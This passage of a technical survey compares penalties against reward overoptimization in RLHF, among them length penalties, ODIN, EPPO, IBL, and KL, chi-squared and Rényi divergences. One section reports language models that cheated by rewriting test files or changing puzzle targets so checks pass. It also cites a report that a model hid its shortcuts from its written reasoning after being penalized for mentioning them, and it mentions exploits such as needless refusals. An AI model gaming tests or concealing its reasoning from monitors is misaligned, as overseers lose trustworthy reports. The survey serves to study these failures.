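The two penalized policies have the same proxy reward and nearly the same judged quality, but one writes responses a third longer than the other. The stronger KL penalty did not shorten responses on this dataset, though on WebGPT it cut the average from 230 tokens to 120. A KL penalty can thus correct length bias as a side effect of keeping the policy close to the reference model, but only a length penalty targets that bias directly.

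Choosing the right size for the penalty is difficult. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, point out that the penalty should depend on how reward and length vary together, which changes as the policy changes. The cost per token that leaves the reward uncorrelated with length is

Cov(r, |y|) / Var(|y|)

For a correlation of 0.7, the slope of reward on length is 0.7σ divided by the standard deviation of the lengths, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Singhal and colleagues use a penalty of σ/N per token. With N = 250, this matches the slope only if the lengths have a standard deviation of 175 tokens. If the standard deviation is 50 tokens, the penalty would need to be 3.5 times larger. Chen and colleagues replaced σ/N with a constant that they tuned by hand. A constant penalty can also be absorbed exactly into the reference distribution, whereas one that contains σ changes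 during training.

### Taking length out of the reward model

Instead of penalizing length during reinforcement learning, a developer can train a reward model that ignores it. ODIN is a reward model with two outputs, a quality score r_Q and a length score r_L, computed from the same internal features. Chen and colleagues fit the sum of the two scores to people's comparisons and add a second loss:

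|corr(r_Q, |y|)| − corr(r_L, |y|)

Minimizing this loss pushes the correlation between the quality score and length towards zero and makes the length score track length as closely as possible. A third loss keeps the weights of the two outputs perpendicular, so that they rely on different features. After training, the developers discard the length score and use only the quality score, r_Q, as the reward.

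ODIN's quality score had a correlation of −0.03 with length and an accuracy of 69.2% on held-out comparisons, against 70.1% for an ordinary reward model. But much of the length bias remained. When people preferred the shorter response, the ordinary model agreed with them 39.3% of the time and ODIN 45.4%, which is still worse than guessing. This may be because the loss measures correlation across a batch of prompts, while each comparison is between two responses to the same prompt.

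Since GPT-4 tends to favour long responses as a judge, Chen and colleagues compared policies at equal average length. A length penalty improved the scores GPT-4 gave at a given length, and ODIN improved them more, although the researchers could do fewer runs with the penalty. Strengthening the KL penalty prevented excessive length but lowered the scores, because the policy stayed close to its starting point. In a small study with eight student raters, people preferred the ODIN policies to policies trained with the ordinary reward model at each of three lengths.

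A length penalty and ODIN both assume that length bias is linear. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, tested this by training a small network to predict the reward from length alone. The predicted reward rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off and in some cases fell slightly.

A linear penalty that is right for short responses therefore overcorrects long ones. Suppose the bias adds 0.01 per token for the first 100 tokens and nothing after that. A 300-token response is overrated by 1, but a penalty of 0.01 per token subtracts 3. Its score ends up 2 too low, and at β = 0.5 the optimal policy's probability of producing it, relative to an unbiased response, is too small by a factor of about 55.

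Zhao and colleagues alternate between fitting the small network to the current reward model and training the reward model to predict people's choices while staying uncorrelated with the network's output. On Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on comparisons where people preferred the shorter response rose from 56.9% to 65.7%, compared with 59.5% for ODIN and 59.0% for a linear penalty. Accuracy on comparisons where people preferred the longer response fell from 80.7% to 73.6%.

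They then used each reward model to relabel comparisons for DPO and measured win rates corrected for GPT-4's length bias. The nonlinear method reached 62.2%, ODIN 58.9%, the uncorrected reward model 58.6% and the linear penalty 57.7%. The order on Gemma2-9B was similar, but the margins were smaller. These tests involve little optimization pressure, because DPO used a fixed set of responses and the other test, best-of-8 sampling, moves the policy at most 1.2 nats. The results show that the nonlinear correction gives a better reward model, but not that the correction still works after long training.

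The belief behind all these corrections may be partly wrong. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people often want detail, and that the correct correlation between quality and length may not be zero. If a policy already writes short, vague answers, a length penalty makes its answers worse. A KL penalty can't be wrong in this way because it isn't based on any belief about length.

### Penalties on detected cheating

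Coding tasks allow more specific penalties, because a program can check for particular kinds of cheating. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small environment in which cheating is easy to measure. The model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. It receives one file that states the puzzle and another that tests the answer, and it can edit both. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes. The true reward, which training never uses, is 1 only if the expression solves the original puzzle. A response counts as cheating if it earns the proxy reward but not the true reward.

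Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models with reinforcement learning alone, and only two learned to cheat. They then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, which had sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer. Only 1.2% of the solutions were cheats, and the fine-tuned models hardly ever cheated at first. But several began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and Qwen2.5-7B ended up cheating in over 96% of its responses.

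A penalty on KL divergence from the fine-tuned model offers little protection here, because that model already uses the exploit some of the time. If the model can't solve a puzzle but cheats on it 1% of the time, cheating is the only way to earn a reward, and at β = 0.1 the optimal policy cheats in 99.6% of its responses.

A penalty on cheating works only if it covers the way the model cheats. When the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B cheated, it rewrote the test file so that the test always passed. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, changed the target to a number it could reach and never edited the test file. A penalty for editing the test file would therefore have covered practically all of the first model's cheating and none of the second's. In this environment a developer can catch every case by comparing both files with the originals, but real tasks seldom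 allow such a complete check. To find cheating on ordinary coding benchmarks, Khalifa and colleagues had to use another language model, GPT-5-nano, to read each solution.

An imperfect detector also changes which cheats survive. In the earlier coding example, a penalty of 0.5 on fake solutions cuts their share of passing code from 25% to 0.2%. If the detector misses one fake in ten, the share falls only to 3.4%, and nearly all the remaining fakes are ones the detector misses. These missed fakes rise from 2.5% of passing code to 3.2%, because the probability removed from detected fakes goes to everything else that passes. Google described a related effect in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). After a training run accidentally penalized shortcuts that a model discussed in its written reasoning, the model took a larger share of its shortcuts without mentioning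 them.

In this example, a detector therefore raises the true reward at the optimum but also makes the remaining errors harder to find. A KL penalty doesn't have the second effect. Detected and undetected fakes earn the same reward, so the penalty leaves the odds between them unchanged.

### A penalty on the policy's hidden states

EPPO, the energy-loss method, uses the policy's internal activations to look for signs of exploitation, rather than features visible in a response, such as length and file edits. It penalizes the policy when its energy loss, the drop in total activation size across the final layer, differs from the reference model's. EPPO averages the energy loss over a response's tokens and records the reference model's value for each prompt before training. With the coefficient η at 35, the best setting for dialogue, a difference of 0.1 reduces the reward by 3.5 units.

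The penalty is based on the belief that exploiting the reward goes with unusually high energy loss. Miao and colleagues found this pattern in four language models and on two tasks, using GPT-4 to label the exploits in dialogue. They also found that responses with very high energy loss depended less on the prompt, measured by how much easier the response is to predict when the prompt is known. This makes some sense for exploits such as padding and needless refusals, which read much the same whatever the question. But the evidence is correlational, and an exploit that stays close to the question might not raise the energy loss.

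EPPO uses the reference model as its standard, as a KL penalty does, but it measures departures in activations rather than in probabilities. One measure can change while the other stays the same. In models such as Llama 3, every layer rescales its input to a standard size before using it. If the token embeddings and everything that each layer adds to them are doubled, all the activations passed between layers double, and so does the energy loss. But every response keeps the same probability (apart from the effect of a tiny constant in the rescaling formula), because the rescaling cancels the doubling wherever the network uses the activations.

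Two models can therefore define the same policy but receive different EPPO penalties. A KL penalty or entropy bonus can't distinguish them, because it depends only on probabilities. For the same reason, the EPPO penalty can't be absorbed into a fixed reference distribution. PPO treats the penalty as a fixed number for each sampled response, so it doesn't directly train the policy to rescale its activations. Other changes to the weights still shift the penalty constantly.

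### Is the energy-loss penalty an entropy bonus?

Miao and colleagues nevertheless interpret EPPO as a form of entropy regularization. They rely on a bound on the entropy of the model's output Y:

H(Y) ≤ E[(ΔE + a)²] / (2s²) + log √(2πs²)

Here ΔE is the energy loss, s is a positive constant, and a is the average size of the final layer's output minus the average size of its input. The paper argues that when the energy loss is below −a, increasing the loss lowers the bound, so penalizing energy loss keeps the entropy from falling too far.

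An upper bound on entropy can't make a policy's responses varied, because a policy that always gives the same response satisfies the bound just as well as a varied one. Raising the bound allows more entropy but doesn't produce any. An entropy bonus, by contrast, rewards the policy for every nat of entropy.

The bound also depends on the wrong property of the energy loss, its variance. Since a is defined as minus the average energy loss, E[(ΔE + a)²] equals that variance. If training raised every response's energy loss by the same amount, a would change to match and the bound would stay the same. But the researchers observed a general rise in energy loss, which is what EPPO penalizes.

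Another problem with the proof is that it assumes the prompt completely determines the response. Under that assumption, the entropy of responses to any one prompt is zero, and H(Y) measures only how responses differ between prompts. But an entropy bonus rewards variety among responses to the same prompt, which the proof sets to zero. The assumption was also false in the experiments, where the policy sampled its responses at random. EPPO may still preserve variety in practice, but showing that would require measuring the entropy during training.

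### A penalty on distance in the reward model's latent space

IBL, the latent-space penalty, uses information from the reward model, InfoRM. An encoder in InfoRM compresses each response into a short vector, and IBL penalizes that vector's distance from the distribution of reference-response vectors, scaled by the distribution's spread in each direction.

If the reference vectors have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a shift of 0.5 counts as a scaled distance of 0.5 in the first direction and 5 in the second. Miao and colleagues found that the scaled distance separated exploits from normal responses and the ordinary distance did not.

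The encoder adds random noise to each vector, but it doesn't change during reinforcement learning, so a given response's expected penalty stays the same. Adding IBL to an objective with a KL penalty is therefore exactly equivalent to changing the reference distribution. With γ and β both 0.1, each unit of distance divides a response's reference probability by e. But the published objective has no KL term, so its optimum is a single response, the one with the highest reward after subtracting the penalty.

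InfoRM without the penalty belongs to a different group of methods, which improve the reward model before reinforcement learning starts. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) presents another method in this group, though its title makes it easy to confuse with EPPO and IBL. The method adds a text-generation loss while training the reward model, so that the model's hidden states keep more of what the original language model learned. This improves the score r(x, y) but doesn't penalize the policy, so a developer could train a reward model this way and then add any of the six regularizers.

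### How far the latent-space penalty is pessimism

The claim that IBL amounts to pessimism has a proper derivation behind it. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, h(y), and the comparisons determine the weights only up to some error. The plausible weights then form an ellipsoid around the best estimate. For any single response, the lowest reward that these weights allow is

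estimated reward − √B · √(h(y)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ h(y))

where B sets the size of the ellipsoid and Σ describes the spread of the reference responses' features. The second term has the same form as the IBL penalty, with the distance measured from zero instead of from the reference mean.

The derivation assumes a linear reward, but InfoRM computes its reward from the vector with a small neural network. It also assumes that the features average zero, which training encourages but doesn't guarantee. Miao and colleagues insert the reference mean into the formula only at the end. An earlier step is valid only if the features average zero, and in that case inserting the mean changes nothing.

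A more serious problem is that the proof assumes the two responses in a comparison are independent, even though they answer the same prompt. Comparisons provide information about the weights only through the differences between two responses, so the correct Σ measures how much paired responses differ. The proof replaces it with the spread of all reference responses. For example, a feature might be high for every answer to a medical question and low for every other answer. IBL treats this feature's weight as well known because the feature varies widely across the reference responses, but the comparisons provide almost no information about the weight because the feature hardly differs within a pair.

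The proof also swaps the order of averaging over responses and taking the worst case over the reward model's weights. True pessimism about the reward model uses the one set of weights that is worst for the policy as a whole. IBL takes a separate worst case for each response and then averages, which is never less pessimistic and can be much more so. Suppose a policy splits its probability equally between two responses with features h and −h. Under a linear reward, any error in the weights that lowers one response's reward raises the other's by the same amount. The policy's average reward is therefore certain, but IBL still penalizes both responses in full.

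The equivalence is thus exact only for an idealized version of the method, and it covers only what the encoder retains. Miao and colleagues found that outliers in an ordinary reward model's latent space did not reliably correspond to exploits, so the penalty can't simply be moved to another reward model. Even in InfoRM's own space, one encoder supplies both the reward and the distance, so an exploit with the same vector as an excellent ordinary answer would get a high reward and a low penalty.

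### What the comparisons between penalties show

Miao and colleagues compared IBL with a KL penalty on four language models, using InfoRM as the reward model with both and GPT-4 as the judge. On Llama3-8B and AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions, IBL won 50% of comparisons against the KL penalty, tied 39% and lost 11%. Against InfoRM with no penalty, it won only 26% and lost 22%. They had found no clear overoptimization with InfoRM on these prompts, so IBL had little to correct, while the KL penalty still limited the policy's improvement.

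The pattern differed on prompts that test harmlessness, where some overoptimization remained. There IBL won 44% and lost 18% against no penalty, and won 32% and lost 26% against a KL penalty. So IBL's advantage over the KL penalty was much smaller where there were real errors to prevent. This fits the idea that a KL penalty guards against many errors but penalizes every departure, whether or not it is an error.

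The information in IBL also helped as a signal for when to stop training. On Llama2-7B, the researchers trained a policy with an ordinary reward model and no penalty, and stopped when the share of outliers in InfoRM's latent space began to rise. This policy had a higher win rate than one trained with a KL penalty. The result fits the early-stopping view, but the researchers chose the stopping time using InfoRM, a second reward model that training did not otherwise use.

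For EPPO, the results on Llama3-8B and AlpacaFarm were as follows, again with GPT-4 as the judge:

| Opponent | EPPO wins | Ties | EPPO loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with no penalty | 68% | 20% | 12% |
| Length penalty | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| Mean of an ensemble | 57% | 27% | 16% |
| KL penalty | 51% | 29% | 20% |
| Ensemble mean minus variance | 49% | 30% | 21% |
| Worst case of an ensemble | 45% | 32% | 23% |
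| InfoRM | 39% | 36% | 25% |

A badly chosen KL penalty doesn't explain EPPO's lead. The researchers tried five strengths from 0.0001 to 0.5, and the table shows the best of them on this dataset. EPPO's win rate against the others ranged from 56% to 65%. But on Mistral-7B with harmlessness prompts, EPPO led the KL penalty only slightly, winning 36% of comparisons and losing 34%.

The length penalty's results are the most informative about whether the methods correct different errors. The win rate of PPO with a length penalty declined late in training, although less than that of PPO with no penalty. Miao and colleagues attribute this decline to exploits unrelated to length, such as refusing harmless requests. A length penalty doesn't contain the information needed to prevent such refusals. The methods also overlap somewhat. IBL shortened responses on two datasets even though neither its formula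 nor InfoRM's includes length, presumably because padded responses were outliers in the latent space.

If two methods use different information, combining them should help. EPPO with InfoRM as its reward model won 44% of comparisons against InfoRM alone, tied 34% and lost 22%. With an ordinary reward model, EPPO won 39% and lost 25% against the same opponent. EPPO's lead thus grew from 14 points to 22 when it used InfoRM. These results suggest that the policy's activations contain something that InfoRM misses. They are weaker evidence that InfoRM contributes something EPPO misses, because the experiment didn't compare the combination directly with EPPO alone.

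All of these results depend heavily on GPT-4. Its preference for long responses probably counts against the length penalty, and the EPPO comparisons don't correct for it. GPT-4 also labelled many of the exploits that led the researchers to both penalties, checking for repetition, needless caution and irrelevant content. An exploit that GPT-4 can't detect would therefore go unlabelled and wouldn't lower the win rate. Two human experts checked 200 dialogue responses and agreed with 97.5% of GPT-4's labels. They also preferred EPPO to the KL penalty by 49% to 19%, close to GPT-4's result, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred it by 50% to 23%.

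These checks make it unlikely that EPPO's lead is only an artifact of one judge. They don't show whether EPPO or IBL has a better true-reward curve than a KL penalty, because the win rates compare finished policies rather than policies at equal KL divergence. The RLCD experiment, in which two runs with the same proxy reward produced responses of very different lengths, remains the clearest evidence that penalties with different information produce different policies.

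## Does the form of the penalty matter when reward errors are extreme?

Two penalties can also produce different policies even when they use the same information. The KL penalty and the chi-squared and Rényi penalties that some researchers have proposed as replacements all depend only on the ratio π(y)/π₀(y), but they differ in how steeply they grow with it. The difference is largest for responses that are extremely rare under the reference model and that the proxy greatly overrates.

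### Light and heavy tails

An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x falls more slowly than exp(−tx) as x grows, for every positive t. Otherwise it is light-tailed. Normal and exponential distributions have light tails, while a power law such as 1/x³ has a heavy one. When the error is heavy-tailed, its exponential average is infinite at every β, so the earlier guarantee for KL penalties gives no finite bound.

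*Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. One way to construct such a policy is to raise the total probability of all responses scoring above a high threshold x to c/x, which adds about c or more to the average reward. The KL divergence is at most about (c/x) · log(1/p), where p is the reference model's probability of a score above x. The table gives the KL divergence in nats for c = 10.

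| Probability of a score above x | x = 1,000 | x = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/x³ | 0.15 | 0.0003 |
| exp(−x) | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 5,000 | 5 million |

With the power law, the same gain in reward requires less and less KL divergence as the threshold rises. The penalized objective therefore has no maximum, however large β is. These policies still respond like the reference model nearly all the time, so if the true reward is light-tailed, it hardly changes. The paper's title refers to this outcome, in which the proxy reward grows without limit and the true reward ends up no higher than at the start.

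The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. *Catastrophic Goodhart* suggests that training would more likely push both the proxy reward and the KL divergence up without limit. It describes a greater concern when developers hold the KL divergence at a fixed target, because a policy could then gain more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by improving its ordinary responses. The paper gives only an informal argument for this.

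### Light tails are not enough

*Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the true reward at the KL optimum grows without limit as β falls to zero. Lowering β raises the error as well as the true reward, but because the two are independent, raising the error doesn't change the distribution of true reward, and the policy improves as if the proxy had no errors.

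Real errors are not independent of the true reward. The paper gives an example in which the true reward is normal with variance 1, and the proxy adds noise with variance 4 only to responses whose true reward is between −1 and 1. The noise averages zero at every level of true reward and has a light tail. Yet if a developer keeps only responses whose proxy reward is above a very high threshold, nearly all of them come from the noisy band, so their average true reward can't grow beyond about 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but the selected responses cluster at the top of the band, so it should be 1.)

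Heavy-tailed reward errors could explain why the true reward fell in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. But *Catastrophic Goodhart* argues that dependence between the error and the true reward is the more likely cause, because the reward models it tested appeared to have light tails.

### Measurements of real reward models

Those tests covered two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. The researchers scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with Starling. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama responses were approximately normal. One outlier made Starling's scores on random tokens harder to classify, but they were consistent with a light tail.

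Sampling gives little information about the far tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best sequence they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the Llama model. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the reference model, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. The sequences they found were far too improbable, and their rewards far too low, to cause the kind of catastrophe the theorem describes, though a better search might find stronger exploits.

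Later evidence is similar for ordinary text but less reassuring under attack. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that widely used open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts. The researchers also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy to attack an 8-billion-parameter reward model by passing it raw tokens without the prompt. With a KL penalty, the rewards had a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. This doesn't establish that they were heavy-tailed in the technical sense, since an exponential distribution also has a heavier tail than a normal one but is technically light-tailed. The measurement also describes trained policies, whereas the theorem concerns rewards under the reference model.

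### A rare response with an enormous score

Suppose that a group of responses has a total probability of 10⁻¹² under the reference model and a proxy reward of one million, and that all other responses score 0. A policy that gives these responses one time in a thousand has an average reward of 1,000. Its KL divergence is

0.001 · log(0.001/10⁻¹²) + 0.999 · log 0.999 ≈ 0.02 nats

At β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.002 units of reward, compared with a gain of 1,000. The KL-optimal policy would produce these responses almost exclusively unless β were above about 36,000.

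The chi-squared divergence squares the ratio instead of taking its logarithm:

χ²(π, π₀) = E₀[(π(y)/π₀(y) − 1)²] = E[π(y)/π₀(y)] − 1

As before, E₀ averages over the reference model's responses and E over the policy's. The ratio for the exploiting responses is a billion, so the divergence is about 0.001 times a billion, or one million. Now suppose training maximizes

E[r(y)] − (β/2) · χ²(π, π₀)

At β = 0.1, the penalty for this policy is 50,000, far more than the gain. The optimum for this objective is

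π(y) = π₀(y) · max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β)

where λ makes the probabilities add up to one. A response's probability grows linearly with its reward, not exponentially, and responses with rewards below λ disappear altogether. In the example, the optimal policy gives the exploiting responses one time in 100,000.

### Why the variance of the error is enough

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares. Let e(y) be the amount by which the proxy overrates a response, with mean m and standard deviation σ under the reference model. Since π/π₀ − 1 averages zero under the reference model, one can subtract m from the error without changing the result:

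E[e] − E₀[e] = E₀[(π/π₀ − 1) · (e − m)] ≤ σ · √χ²(π, π₀)

The error's contribution to the average proxy reward therefore can't rise by more than σ times the square root of the chi-squared divergence, even when the error depends on the true reward. In the example, if the whole million is error, σ is 10⁶ · √(10⁻¹²), or 1, and √χ² is 1,000. The limit is then 1,000, which is exactly how much the average reward rises.

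A KL guarantee requires the exponential of the reward error to have a finite average, while this one requires only that the error have finite variance. It therefore covers the 1/x³ tail in the table, but not a tail of 1/x² or heavier, which has infinite variance.

### Coverage

Theorists often work with the coverage coefficient, C(π) = E[π(y)/π₀(y)], which equals 1 + χ². It measures how well samples from the reference model cover the responses that a policy gives, with a low coefficient meaning good coverage. A policy that always gives the same response has a coefficient of 1/p, where p is the reference model's probability for that response.

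Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use it to prove a guarantee for training on a fixed set of comparisons. Suppose the reward model's root-mean-square error is ε on the reference model's responses. By the inequality above, a policy at distance s = √χ² can gain roughly ε · s from errors, while its penalty is (β/2) · s². The difference is never more than ε²/(2β), however far the policy moves. The trained policy's true reward therefore falls short of any chosen competitor's by at most a constant times

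√(C · ε²) + β · C + ε²/β

where C is the competitor's coverage coefficient. The second term arises because the penalty also holds back good policies. With ε = 0.1 and C = 4, a β of 0.05 makes each of the three terms equal to 0.2.

Bad policies don't appear in this bound, so the comparisons don't need to cover them. Guarantees for ordinary DPO depend instead on the worst-covered policy that training could produce. Huang and colleagues also show that Liu and colleagues' imitation loss can fail to give the stronger guarantee without a convexity condition that language models don't satisfy.

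Their algorithm, χPO, makes a one-line change to DPO. It replaces β · log(π/π₀) with β · (π/π₀ + log(π/π₀)), which combines a chi-squared and a KL penalty. The KL penalty is needed because the rearrangement behind DPO fails when the optimal policy gives a response zero probability. They tested χPO on summarization with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and used GPT-4o to judge win rates against a baseline.

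| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At each method's best setting, the difference is within the noise, but χPO does much less damage when β is too small or training runs too long. It also stayed much closer to the reference model in KL divergence at the same β, so the experiment doesn't show that χPO has a better true-reward curve.

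### Best-of-n and its cautious version

Best-of-n sampling has no separate penalty, so the number of samples has to serve as one. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) analyse this trade-off in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that one is good, but also more likely that the reward model badly overrates one. The shortfall in true reward is roughly C/n from the first effect plus √n · ε from the second, where ε is the reward model's error. Even with the best choice of n, the shortfall shrinks only as ε^(2/3). The smallest shortfall any method can achieve is proportional to ε · √C. For an error of 0.001 and a moderate C, best-of-n may therefore lose about 0.01 where 0.001 is possible.

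Their alternative draws responses from the reference model and accepts each with a probability proportional to max(0, r(y) − λ), which reproduces the chi-squared optimum without training. Its guarantee doesn't weaken as n grows. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the number of samples it needs grows roughly as R/β, whereas the same procedure for the KL optimum can need about exp(R/β). At R = 1 and β = 0.1, these come to about 10 and 22,000 samples.

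In the experiments, which method did better depended on the quality of the reward model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Mistral-7B with a weak reward model and 8,192 samples lost 12% of its accuracy under best-of-n and gained 4% under the cautious method. With the strongest reward model, it gained 64% under best-of-n and 53% under the cautious method. In many other combinations of task and model, the differences weren't significant. Huang and colleagues suspect this is because answers to these problems are either right or wrong. In that case, the best policy spreads its probability evenly over the correct answers, and their theory predicts that best-of-n does nearly as well as possible if n is well chosen.

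### Penalties on the states a policy visits

A policy that acts over many steps can also fail because small changes in its actions can lead to situations that the reference policy almost never encounters. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) calls a proxy reasonable if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits. It defines reward hacking as optimizing a policy for such a proxy and getting a lower true reward than the base policy's. This definition is stricter than overoptimization because it excludes a policy whose true reward has fallen from its peak but is still higher than the base policy's.

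The definition leads to a guarantee. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy, and let ρ be their correlation. The proxy then equals ρ times the true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward. By Cauchy–Schwarz, optimization can raise the remainder's average by at most √χ². Rearranging gives

gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy reward − √(1 − ρ²) · √χ²) / ρ

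The proxy's gain can't exceed √χ² either. The bound is therefore positive only if the policy achieves at least 87% of that maximum when ρ = 0.5, or 44% when ρ = 0.9.

The divergence in this bound compares how often the two policies reach each combination of state and action, rather than their action probabilities within each state. Suppose a base policy takes an irreversible action with probability 0.00001 at each step, and a new policy takes it with probability 0.01. The KL divergence between their action probabilities is only 0.06 nats per step. But after 100 steps, the new policy has taken the action in 63% of runs and the base policy in 0.1%. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no form of penalty on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in true reward in general.

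They tested both kinds of penalty in four simulated environments. In the traffic simulation, the true reward was minus the total commuting time, while the proxy was average speed. Without a penalty, the policy learned to block a motorway on-ramp, so traffic on the motorway kept moving fast while the cars on the ramp waited indefinitely. In the insulin simulation, the proxy gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. The table shows the median true reward over five runs (in thousands for traffic and insulin), with each penalty at its best strength.

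| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on actions | KL on states and actions | χ² on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

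What the penalty measured, such as actions or states, usually mattered more than which divergence it used. For pandemic policy and insulin dosing, penalties on actions prevented disaster but gave essentially no improvement over the base policy. Changing from KL to chi-squared made a large difference only in the tomato environment, a small grid world. Penalizing states alone did best for pandemic policy but was erratic for traffic. Choosing the best penalty strength required the true reward, which developers don't normally have.

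For language models trained on single responses, the distinction between states and actions disappears. The prompt is the only state, the whole response is the action, and the policy does not affect which prompt comes next. In one such experiment, the base policy had a true reward of 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered it to 9.16. Training reached 16.81 with the KL penalty and 16.94 with the chi-squared penalty, a difference smaller than the variation between KL runs. The distinction returns when a model uses tools or holds a long conversation, because its actions then affect what it sees next.

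Penalties on visited states are also harder to compute. The researchers had to train a second network to distinguish the two policies' behaviour and use its output to estimate the ratio. Estimates of chi-squared divergence from samples can be far too low, with no sign of the error. In the example with the million-point score, 100 sampled responses would contain no exploit 90% of the time, and the estimated divergence would then be about zero instead of a million.

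### Rényi divergence and very heavy tails

Zhang and colleagues study a family of divergences that includes both KL and a form of chi-squared. The Rényi divergence of order α is

D_α(π, π₀) = log E₀[(π(y)/π₀(y))^α] / (α − 1)

The Rényi divergence D_α approaches the KL divergence as α falls to 1, and equals log(1 + χ²) at α = 2. Higher orders give more weight to large probability ratios. By Hölder's inequality, which generalizes Cauchy–Schwarz, a limit on D_α bounds the effect of any reward error whose α/(α − 1)-th moment is finite. Order 2 requires a finite second moment, while order 3 requires only a finite 1.5th moment, so higher orders work for errors with heavier tails.

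Their theorem covers rewards whose probability of exceeding x falls at least as fast as a constant times exp(−(x/K)^θ), which allows heavy tails when θ is below 1. For any order α above 1, the average proxy reward can then rise by at most an amount of order (D_α + constant)^(1/θ). A limit on D_α therefore prevents the unlimited increases that a KL limit permits. Because of the constants, this bound doesn't shrink to zero as the policy approaches the reference model, unlike the Cauchy–Schwarz bound. Best-of-n sampling also prevents unlimited increases. For θ = 0.5, the expected reward of the best response grows no faster than (log n)².

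It matters whether the divergence is used as a limit or as a penalty. The two give the same policies for KL divergence, but not necessarily for Rényi divergence. In the million-point example, limiting the order-2 Rényi divergence to 0.02 nats keeps the rise in average reward below about 0.14, while a KL limit of 0.02 nats allows a rise of 1,000. But as a penalty with β = 1, the order-2 divergence would deduct only 13.8 from that gain of 1,000, because its formula takes a logarithm. Even a policy that gave only exploiting responses would lose just 27.6 out of a million.

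Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model using the penalty form, with β = 1 throughout. They made the proxy's tail heavier by raising the absolute value of each score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and keeping its sign. With a KL penalty, a stronger reward model's score for the policy rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it rose and levelled off. The attack on raw tokens showed the same difference. But at these orders the Rényi divergence is never smaller than the KL divergence, so using the same β gave the Rényi runs a stronger penalty. Without KL runs at larger β, we can't tell whether the form of the penalty or its strength made the difference.

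### What remains when rewards are bounded

A bounded reward has no heavy tail, and many rewards are already bounded. The rule-based reward in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, for instance, runs from −2 to 1. Even a learned reward is technically bounded, since a model with a maximum response length can produce only finitely many responses. *Catastrophic Goodhart* therefore treats an error as heavy-tailed in practice if it takes very large values and fits a heavy-tailed distribution over its actual range. According to the paper, bounding the reward prevents the catastrophe, and developers can do this by clipping scores.

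Clipping discards useful information when extreme rewards are accurate. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so a trading agent with clipped rewards would have no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one. This seems a minor concern for most language tasks. Some training algorithms already limit extreme scores. Zhang and colleagues used GRPO, which in its standard form rescales the rewards of each group of sampled responses to a standard deviation of one. In a group of eight, no response can then score more than about 2.6 standard deviations above the average.

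Bounding the rewards shrinks the difference between the penalties but doesn't eliminate it. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the KL optimum can multiply a response's probability by as much as exp(R/β), and the chi-squared optimum by at most 1 + R/β. Suppose the developer clips the million-point score to 10. At β = 0.1, the KL optimum still consists almost entirely of exploiting responses, while the chi-squared optimum produces them with probability at most 10⁻¹⁰. Under the KL penalty, exploiting responses stay rarer than ordinary ones only if β is above about 0.36. If good responses also reach the cap, however, clipping alone is enough, because by the filter property the exploits can't become more common relative to those good responses at any β.

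Huang and colleagues illustrate the bounded case with four responses. A safe response has a probability of one half under the reference model and a true reward of 0.5. Two others are so rare that the comparison data probably contain neither, and one has a true reward of 1 and the other 0. The fourth response takes up the remaining probability and is worth 0. Suppose the reward model confuses the two rare responses, each with a probability of 0.0005. The optimal policies then have these true rewards:

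| β | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
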